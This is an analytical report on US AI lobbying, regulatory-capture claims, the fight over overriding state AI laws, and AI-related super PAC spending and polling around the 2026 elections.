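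Filers do not have to say on the form which side they took. Anthropic listed the GUARD Act and the KIDS Act, the two main bills on children and chatbots, and wrote only that it had lobbied on their AI provisions. Filers also do not have to break down their spending by subject. Henshall (2024) noted in TIME that nobody outside the largest technology companies knows how much of their lobbying budget goes to AI.

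The lists of bills can also be out of date. The lobbying firm Allegiance Strategies (2026) reported $30,000 for three months' work for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity. Its list for spring 2026 includes more than a dozen bills that expired in January 2025. Anthropic was still listing the diffusion rule on chip exports a year after the administration said it would rescind the rule. Anthropic also repeated most of its list under three headings (computers, science and defense), so counting mentions would make its interest in those bills look three times as large.

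The totals leave out advertising, campaign donations, grants to think tanks, testimony to Congress and written comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines such comments as a way of getting evidence to regulators. An executive who phones the president twice a year also does not have to be listed as a lobbyist. If Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did help to stop the signing ceremony in May 2026, their calls may not appear in these reports.

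### What companies and safety groups spend

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Most of the first column comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*. The exact figure for Anthropic is the one it reported (Anthropic, 2026). The second column comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

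Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported spending about $7.5 million in the same months, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

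POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter (7.5 / 1.23), but their own reported totals for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. Counting outside firms twice would make POGO's figure higher, though there may be another explanation. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* also puts Anthropic's spending for the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, while the company's own report, as Legilist reproduces it, gives $840,000. Following one source over time is safer than comparing figures from different sources.

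Totals for all AI lobbying are even less reliable. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That would put the first quarter of 2025 at about $39 million, which is above the record reported for the last quarter of that year, so the two analyses must have counted differently. Counting lobbyists instead of dollars avoids some of these problems. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) describes Public Citizen's finding that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests.

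Safety groups spend much less. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the larger groups, spent $2.81 million. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* gives $2.1 million, probably for a different period. Either figure is less than half of what Meta spends in one quarter. An organization in Dover, Delaware, filed a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that names "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" as a subject. It had six lobbyists, including a former Republican congressman, and sought funding for CAISI, the government's AI testing office, and for research on controlling AI. It also lobbied on several bills to tighten controls on chip exports, so a researcher who looked only at the bills might have thought its main concern was competition with China.

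Anthropic asks Congress for safety rules and reports more lobbying than OpenAI or Nvidia, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action oversimplified when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Companies also lobby for things besides rules, and Anthropic's reports mention health care, Pentagon contracts and power for data centers. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, thinks the lobbying has been as much about deterring regulation as about asking the government for an industrial policy that helps AI companies.

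### Why spending is not influence

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry began spending heavily on Trump's incoming administration in late 2024 and then got clear "returns" in influence over policy. The order of events fits that claim, but Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's AI order in July 2024, before most of this money arrived. Donors may have given money to a president who already intended to adopt the policies they wanted, perhaps to secure his goodwill.

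Companies may also spend more because they are losing. Steinhauser thinks AI companies spend so much because the public is demanding regulation. In the quarter of early 2026 when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company spent more than four times as much on lobbying as it had a year earlier. By contrast, Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) observed that Nvidia was "securing major wins in Washington" while spending less than other technology giants. Nvidia's chief executive could get a meeting with the president, and the value of that access is hard to estimate in dollars.

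The best-known study of money and policy is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They randomly sampled 98 issues that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for up to four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money won only about half the time, and having senior officials as allies predicted success much better than having more money did.

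Baumgartner and his colleagues did not conclude that money is useless. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, which made them harder to compare. Existing policy already reflected rich groups' past wins, so those groups mostly needed to prevent change. The study also predates the unlimited election spending that the Supreme Court allowed in 2010, and its findings on issues with lobbyists on both sides may not apply to an obscure clause that only one company has noticed.

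Applied to AI, this finding implies that the same lobbying budget should be much more effective at blocking a federal licensing law than at getting Congress to override state laws. A company opposing a licensing law wins if Congress does nothing, which is what Congress usually does, while overriding state laws requires Congress to pass a bill.

### Three ways to measure influence

The political scientist Andreas Dür has compared three methods of measuring what lobbying achieves. The simplest is attributed influence, or asking informed people who was influential. The Harvard researchers who counted AI bills did some of this when they interviewed congressional staff. People involved in politics see things that outsiders miss, but they also repeat what others say about who is powerful, and they may never learn of a phone call that killed a bill.

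Preference attainment compares the outcome with what a group wanted:

score = 1 − (distance from outcome to goal) / (distance from starting point to goal)

The industry officials who asked for 14-day reviews of new models and got 30 days in Trump's June 2026 order scored 79% on this measure. The method does not rely on admissions from anyone involved. But it counts lucky outcomes as success, and a group that privately wants 30 days can ask for 14 and look less successful than it was. The researcher must also choose a starting point. If a group likes existing policy, its goal is the same as the starting point, so the formula divides by zero unless the researcher measures from the proposal the group opposed.

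Process tracing can separate influence from luck, but it covers one decision at a time and depends on records that lobbyists have little reason to keep. It can also miss earlier influence, such as a company persuading everyone that a bill was not worth drafting.

### What people mean by regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect this in AI: the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn for advice to the companies they would be regulating. The paper also cites a very broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition would include the teenagers' campaign for the Take It Down Act.

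For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies might influence AI policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned ordinary advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, such as through funding, and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches officials. Seven thought that officials defer to industry figures because of their status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

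These numbers measure experts' perceptions, so the study is an example of attributed influence. An interviewee who described academic capture had not necessarily seen it change a policy. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. David Sacks, by contrast, means too much regulation when he accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, so people who agree that AI policy is "captured" can want opposite remedies.

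### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how moral campaigners and profit-seekers can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales, once common in the American South. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban, and the bootleggers could give them money. The two groups did not have to talk to each other or approve of each other.

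In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a cartel protected by regulation. Licensing was the obvious example, since both Sam Altman of OpenAI and people who feared extinction had supported it.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists model predicts that companies that would profit from a rule will want it at least as much in private as in public, whatever reason they give for supporting it. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests the opposite. Henshall found that companies that sounded cooperative in public tended to push for permissive or voluntary rules in private. By May 2025 Altman publicly opposed requiring advance approval. No licensing law passed, and OpenAI does not seem to have fought for one, which casts doubt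 on the idea that it wanted licensing to keep out competitors.

Perhaps OpenAI wanted rules in 2023 that would keep out competitors, then preferred having no rules at all once that became possible under Trump. The R Street Institute thinks the White House's change in tone probably explains part of Altman's change of position. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly for fear of regulatory capture, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, and that large ones have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. It also expects pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose income AI threatens and who could ask a regulator for protection.

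Bootleggers, the companies that stand to profit from a policy, can support deregulation as well. WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan* quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, who told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that different rules in 50 states help "deep-pocketed" companies and hurt small ones. The argument is reasonable, but some of the industry's richest companies were also asking for the state rules to be removed, and concern for struggling startups gave their coalition a respectable reason.

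### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Space Daily reports that he also accused the company of keeping Democratic staffers to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in a blog post that, according to the Washington Examiner, stressed the company's cooperation with the Trump administration. He pointed to Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon and its praise for much of the AI Action Plan. He answered the charge of regulatory capture by writing that startups were among the company's most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

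The disclosures give some support to the claim about staff. Of the three lobbyists Anthropic newly listed in early 2026, one had worked in Biden's White House and another in his Defense Department. Those two would be an unusual choice for lobbying a Republican president, but they could help win the Democratic votes any AI bill would need in the Senate. We cannot tell from their previous jobs what they asked for.

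The California exemption counters the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small companies, but it is a weaker argument against the claim that regulation would help Anthropic. A company that has already hired safety researchers and written safety policies may find new rules cheaper to follow than a rival that has not. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Earle reports that some members of Congress shared this suspicion.

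Sacks's charge is also correct only if the fear is a tactic. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so plain insincerity is unlikely. His motives could still be mixed, since in Yandle's terms one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. A founder who believes that AI is dangerous and that his own company is the most careful will naturally think that rules favoring careful companies are good for the world.

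If this was a strategy, it had gone badly by June 2026, when the government's directive led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. That is only weak evidence that there was no strategy, because strategies can fail. Internal documents would be much better evidence, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety and marketing from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In the Washington Examiner column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that "regulatory capture" is the wrong term because a company can capture only a regulator that already exists. In Carney's view, the large AI companies are fathering the regulations, so they have "custody" from the start. This describes the White House's secret review framework quite well, since selected companies read and edited a draft, but it fits the fight over state laws much less well.

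### The ten-year moratorium

States have passed most of the AI laws in the United States. WCBM reports that all 50 considered AI bills in 2025 and that 38 enacted at least one. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. Other large developers and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also wanted national rules instead of state ones.

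In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to the president's budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. The budget bill was attractive because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on the budget from such bills. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted a share would have to suspend their AI laws.

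Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican votes would be enough to remove it. Josh Hawley had said he would try to remove it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also opposed it. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years and spared state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

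Child-safety campaigners and others objected that companies would use that last clause to attack the laws it was supposed to spare. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying the provision could let large technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

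Opposition to the provision was weaker than the vote suggests. Even Cruz, who had written it, voted to remove it, because by then it had clearly lost and nobody gained from defending it. The decisive contest was for the votes of a handful of Republicans in the preceding days.

### The defense bill and the December order

In November 2025 Trump called for one federal standard, and House leaders looked for a way to attach an override of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Governors and state attorneys general protested again. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, later voiced the common complaint that Congress should not stop states from protecting people "while here in Congress, we do nothing". In early December the leaders left the override out of the bill.

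Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, on the grounds that the laws interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with federal rules. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a bill for Congress.

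An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, and Congress has to pass the bill. The threats in the order could still influence a state that needs the money or does not want to pay for a lawsuit.

In 2026, supporters of overriding state AI laws offered federal safety rules in exchange, first in the Obernolte–Trahan draft and then in the September Senate talks. Neither attempt had produced a law by early December.

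### Scoring the companies

| Attempt | What supporters wanted | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 | 0% |
| Defense bill, December 2025 | Override in a bill that Congress nearly always passes | Leaders left it out | 0% |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Relief from state laws without waiting for Congress | Lawsuits and funding threats, but no override | Low, but above 0% |
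| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year override with federal safety rules | No vote; sponsor later dropped the override | 0% |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Override within a safety bill | Talks stopped | 0% |

Scoring the order precisely would require deciding how much to count a threat. If several states dropped bills because they feared losing broadband money, companies did benefit, and a researcher could look for such cases in the states with the most money at stake. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise would have scored 50% on length alone, and less once its exceptions were included. Supporters also shortened the override they proposed over time, from ten years to five and then three, which suggests they knew their position was weak.

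These scores apply to companies that wanted an override, but Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. Amodei attacked it in The New York Times in June 2025. With the House bill as the baseline, OpenAI scores 0% on the Senate vote and Anthropic scores 100%. Anthropic reported spending $910,000 on lobbying that quarter, and Axios notes that this included lobbying on the AI provisions of the budget bill. Counting that money as industry lobbying for the moratorium would be a mistake.

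Anthropic's 100% also does not show that it influenced the vote. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 attorneys general and 99 senators took the same side, and most of them would have done so even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

The December order is the companies' one partial success, and it fits what Baumgartner and his colleagues found about allies in government. The companies had lost twice in Congress, where lobbying budgets were supposed to matter. They gained a little from the White House, where Sacks, a technology investor, was working and wanted the same thing they did.

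### What beat them

Concern for children is the best explanation for the outcome of the 2025 vote. The June 29 compromise was meant to win over opponents who shared this concern, but it collapsed within about a day when campaigners said its exception was too weak. Blackburn named children first when she withdrew. The December order's exception for state child safety laws also supports this explanation, since people who had just lost on that issue would likely make such a concession.

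Creators helped, and they had money to spend on lobbying. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia, and that the main society of American songwriters and composers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Blackburn's state, which includes Nashville, had passed a law in 2024 protecting singers from AI copies of their voices. The compromise explicitly exempted such laws. But the December order's list of exceptions did not mention creators, which suggests that the White House found creators easier to ignore than parents.

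States' rights gave Republicans a principled reason to vote against their own president's bill. Besides the governors, 260 state lawmakers signed a letter against the ban, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats. Concern for states' rights explains the breadth of the opposition better than it explains Blackburn's vote. She had been willing to accept a five-year ban if children and musicians kept their protection, and a five-year ban infringes on states' rights just as a ten-year ban does.

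The influence of safety advocates is the hardest to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI risk, helped organize the lawmakers' letter and so helped make the states' rights argument. Safety advocates also had a strong interest in the outcome, because the states were their only real chance of getting binding rules on frontier models. California passed such a law in September 2025. But the public reasons that moved Republican senators in July concerned children, musicians and states' rights. The moratorium would probably have failed even if nobody had feared extinction, provided the letter's other organizers could have collected the signatures on their own.

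Safety advocates mattered more in 2026, because a federal safety law had become available only in exchange for overriding state laws, and they could reject that trade. Some did so in their September letter to Senate leaders, and by December the sponsors of all three serious safety bills were also willing to leave stronger state laws in place. Companies that want a national standard now need to find votes for it in a Congress that Democrats will control from January 2027.

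## Election spending, opinion polls and experiments on legislators

AI companies, their investors and their critics all spent money on the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Legislators who think concern about AI helped decide those races have a reason to act on it, but they need to know what voters were concerned about. A vote against a data center because of electricity bills, for example, is not evidence that the voter wants Congress to address extinction risk.

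### Whose money it was

Most of the money went through super PACs, which are not allowed to coordinate with the candidates they support. Super PACs have to report each "independent expenditure", such as an ad attacking a candidate, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Two networks did much of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It received $125 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to the FEC filings in Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

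The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to what it calls industry-affiliated groups. It counts Anthropic as a donor, even though Public First exists to oppose Leading the Future. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), published in October, puts spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million but does not specify whether any of it came from Anthropic.

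FEC filings allow a closer comparison. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by November 6. The figure comes from a tracker that collects new filings every six hours (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). The table shows how much the comparison depends on which group Anthropic is counted in.

| Measure | Industry | Safety groups and allies |
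|---|---|---|
| Gifts, with Anthropic as industry | Over $180 million | – |
| Gifts, with Anthropic as safety | About $140 million | $40 million from Anthropic alone |
| Spending on races, with Public First as safety | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Spending on races, with Public First as industry | At least $48.7 million | At most $23.6 million |

The second row assumes that the Campaign Legal Center counted all of Anthropic's $40 million. The last row moves $20.8 million, the amount Public First's super PACs had spent by July, according to a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed. People can cite the first row to argue that industry is buying Congress, or the third to argue that "doomers" are.

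The amounts given and spent differ partly because Leading the Future did not spend all its money. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Anthropic would object to the last row. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred Public First Action from using its gift on elections. By Koltai's figures, the nonprofit still passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Both can be true if other donors supplied the $24 million, but a large gift for policy education also makes it easier for the nonprofit to spend other donations on campaigns. Outsiders can't check where the $24 million came from because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

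Spending labelled "safety money" may have other motives. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). The groups counted on the safety side also include Guardrails Alliance, which draws on teachers' unions as well as AI workers. Gage classifies it as populist because it objects mainly to who controls AI.

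Even the spending on a single race is uncertain. For Leading the Future's support of one Senate candidate in South Carolina, Gage gives $3.2 million from FEC records and $4.8 million from press reports, while White gives nearly $4.1 million. Adding up every committee's payments would count some money twice, because $40 million of Leading the Future's roughly $52 million went to its own two super PACs, which then spent it. The filings may also obscure who did the work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that the two super PACs sent more than 90% of their spending to a pair of Delaware companies registered on the same day.

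Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) used a wider list of 17 groups and reached a different total, over $237 million raised by June 12.

### What happened in the races

The networks' biggest fight was a June primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

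Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could call Bores's defeat a win, but the $8.1 million spent against him did very little to elect a member of Congress who would leave AI companies alone. The spending might have done more to frighten other legislators, if that was the aim, although they could also see that Bores had received nearly twice as much help as opposition.

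Both networks then spent far less. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The table gives some of the main results. Most come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the later calls come from Gage.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $3.2–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
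| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
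| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

Republicans mostly lost, whichever side had paid for their ads. Public First's results show this especially clearly because it backed candidates from both parties for the same stated reason. Gage lists four of its Democrats, all of whom won, and five of its Republicans, four of whom lost. If voters were rewarding support for AI safety, the Republicans should have done better. Party is a much simpler explanation, since Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

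### Why a win rate proves little

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing candidates who lost. A group can achieve a high win rate by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway.

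Leading the Future's wins also came mostly in safe seats. The same objection applies to its opponents, who can choose to attack candidates who are already likely to lose. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, went "11 for 11" against their targets, though this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nearly all of the targets were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing.

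Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence is. Suppose each of Tomorrow Together's six targets already had an 80% chance of losing. The chance that all six would lose without any help from the group is then:

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

Even if the group's money had made defeat certain, its perfect record would be only about four times as likely as if the money had made no difference. This estimate also treats the six races as independent, although the same national swing affected all of them. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is more informative because it came in a very good year for his party, but a single race is also weak evidence.

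Husted's defeat is also hard to interpret as punishment for opposing AI rules, because he had cosponsored the July bill to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. The crypto industry had spent more than $64 million on the race to help him, so any Ohio voters who were tired of technology money may have been reacting to crypto spending as well as AI spending.

Money can influence legislators without changing who wins. White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of the industry. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving because he worried that a rich, ruthless group would make politicians afraid to speak. Testing this would require comparing what members said and sponsored before and after the money appeared. If members facing a well-funded opponent dropped their AI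 bills and similar members without such an opponent kept theirs, that would be much better evidence of influence than any win rate.

### What the ads talked about

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns paid for by the two networks' super PACs and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad saying that a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also adjusted their message about Trump to suit each party's voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) likewise found that ads for Texas candidates often did not mention AI.

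So a network partly funded by people who think AI could be catastrophic did not necessarily mention that danger to voters. Its strategists probably judged that other subjects would win more votes. A candidate who wins with this help may feel grateful to the donors, but has no reason to conclude that voters want action on extinction risk.

The candidates' own ads mentioned technology much more often. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found what it calls "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress and governor between July and the end of October. Democratic campaigns used them in 125 of those races and Republican campaigns in 28. They most often linked large technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some promised to protect children, and a few warned about AI's dangers. Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, said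 data centers were raising people's bills.

Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and would like Democrats to keep running on the subject. Its study searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "extinction" or "superintelligence", so it would probably have missed an ad that warned only of a machine takeover. The results can therefore show that data centers were a common theme, but not how rarely ads mentioned extinction.

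### What voters told pollsters

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans said they wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and the same people may not think about AI when they vote.

Measures of how much an issue matters to voters come closer to what a politician needs to know. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, a high figure for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections. However, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #85*) note that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, and they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. Their caution deserves some weight because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extinction risk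 and would gain from a bolder claim.

The exit poll's category also combines AI with data centers, so a voter worried about superintelligence and a voter worried about noise from a nearby data center would give the same answer. Local ballot measures separate the two concerns much better. Voters went against data centers in all but one of 41 local measures, the exception being in Harwood, North Dakota. According to a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans oppose having an AI data center built in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life.

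More Americans worry about AI taking jobs than about it causing human extinction. In August 2025, 71% told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. In a YouGov poll that summer, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Both polls came before the agent incidents of 2026, which may have raised concern about extinction. The two questions also differed in more than their subject, so asking the same people to rank extinction, jobs, children's chatbots and local data centers would be a fairer comparison.

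The wording of a question about extinction can greatly change the answer. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans about that year's public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In another survey that spring, it asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

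These results are consistent, because someone can think AI is the least likely threat on the list and still want the government to reduce the risk. But an advocate could cite the 59% as a public demand for action, and a skeptic could cite the 4% as proof that nobody cares. The poll format that makes people choose is more useful for explaining what drives Congress, because legislators also have to choose.

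### What experiments add

Polls can't show whether hearing about a concern changes what a legislator does. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff tested a small part of this in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). With The Future Society, a nonprofit concerned with AI governance, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information or a more generic message. The emails also varied in whether they presented AI as an ethical or an economic issue. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office followed the links or took up an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

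Legislators engaged with stories about as much as with expert information, and with both more than with the generic message. The success of the stories is surprising for such a technical subject, but it fits the history of the Take It Down Act, in which two teenagers' accounts of what had happened to them had a large influence.

The experiment measured attention at a very early stage. Clicks and webinar registrations may come from aides, and they do not show that anyone was persuaded to sponsor a bill. The emails also did not compare extinction with present harms, so the result is not evidence that a story about extinction would work as well as one about an identifiable victim.

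In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi compared public concern about AI's catastrophic risks and its present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

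Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. These results are good evidence against critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, at least in the minutes after reading a headline.

The size of the experiments limits how small a distraction they could have found. They averaged 3,600 people each. If an experiment of that size has four equal groups of 900, the smallest difference between two groups that it will usually detect (four times out of five) is about:

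2.8 × √(2 / 900) ≈ 0.13 standard deviations

That is a small shift in opinion, so a large distraction effect would almost certainly have shown up, though a slight one might not have. Years of news coverage could also have effects that a few headlines don't.

### How far this carries over to Congress

State legislators are a reasonable stand-in for members of Congress in some ways. They face elections, belong to the same two parties and know little about most of the subjects they vote on. But many work part-time with hardly any staff, so a useful email from a nonprofit may be the only briefing on AI they get that month. The same email would probably matter less to a congressional office, which has policy staff and hears from lobbyists constantly.

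Congress can also respond to money, which the emails did not offer. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for donors. This is direct evidence that money gives people access to officials, but not that it changes votes, and the study did not concern AI.

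The findings on the public apply less well to legislators, because survey participants don't have to choose which worry to act on, as a committee chair does. Hoes and Gilardi's result therefore doesn't rule out the kind of competition for time that may have delayed the children's bill in September 2026.

Congress has so few members that it is difficult to test directly which arguments persuade them. Suppose a nonprofit sent half of the 535 members a briefing on extinction and the other half a briefing on chatbots and children, then counted how many in each group cosponsored a frontier safety bill. If 10% of the chatbot group did, about 18% of the extinction group would have to do so for the experiment to reliably detect a difference. Very few briefings have an effect that large. An effect half that size could still decide a close vote, but researchers would probably miss it.
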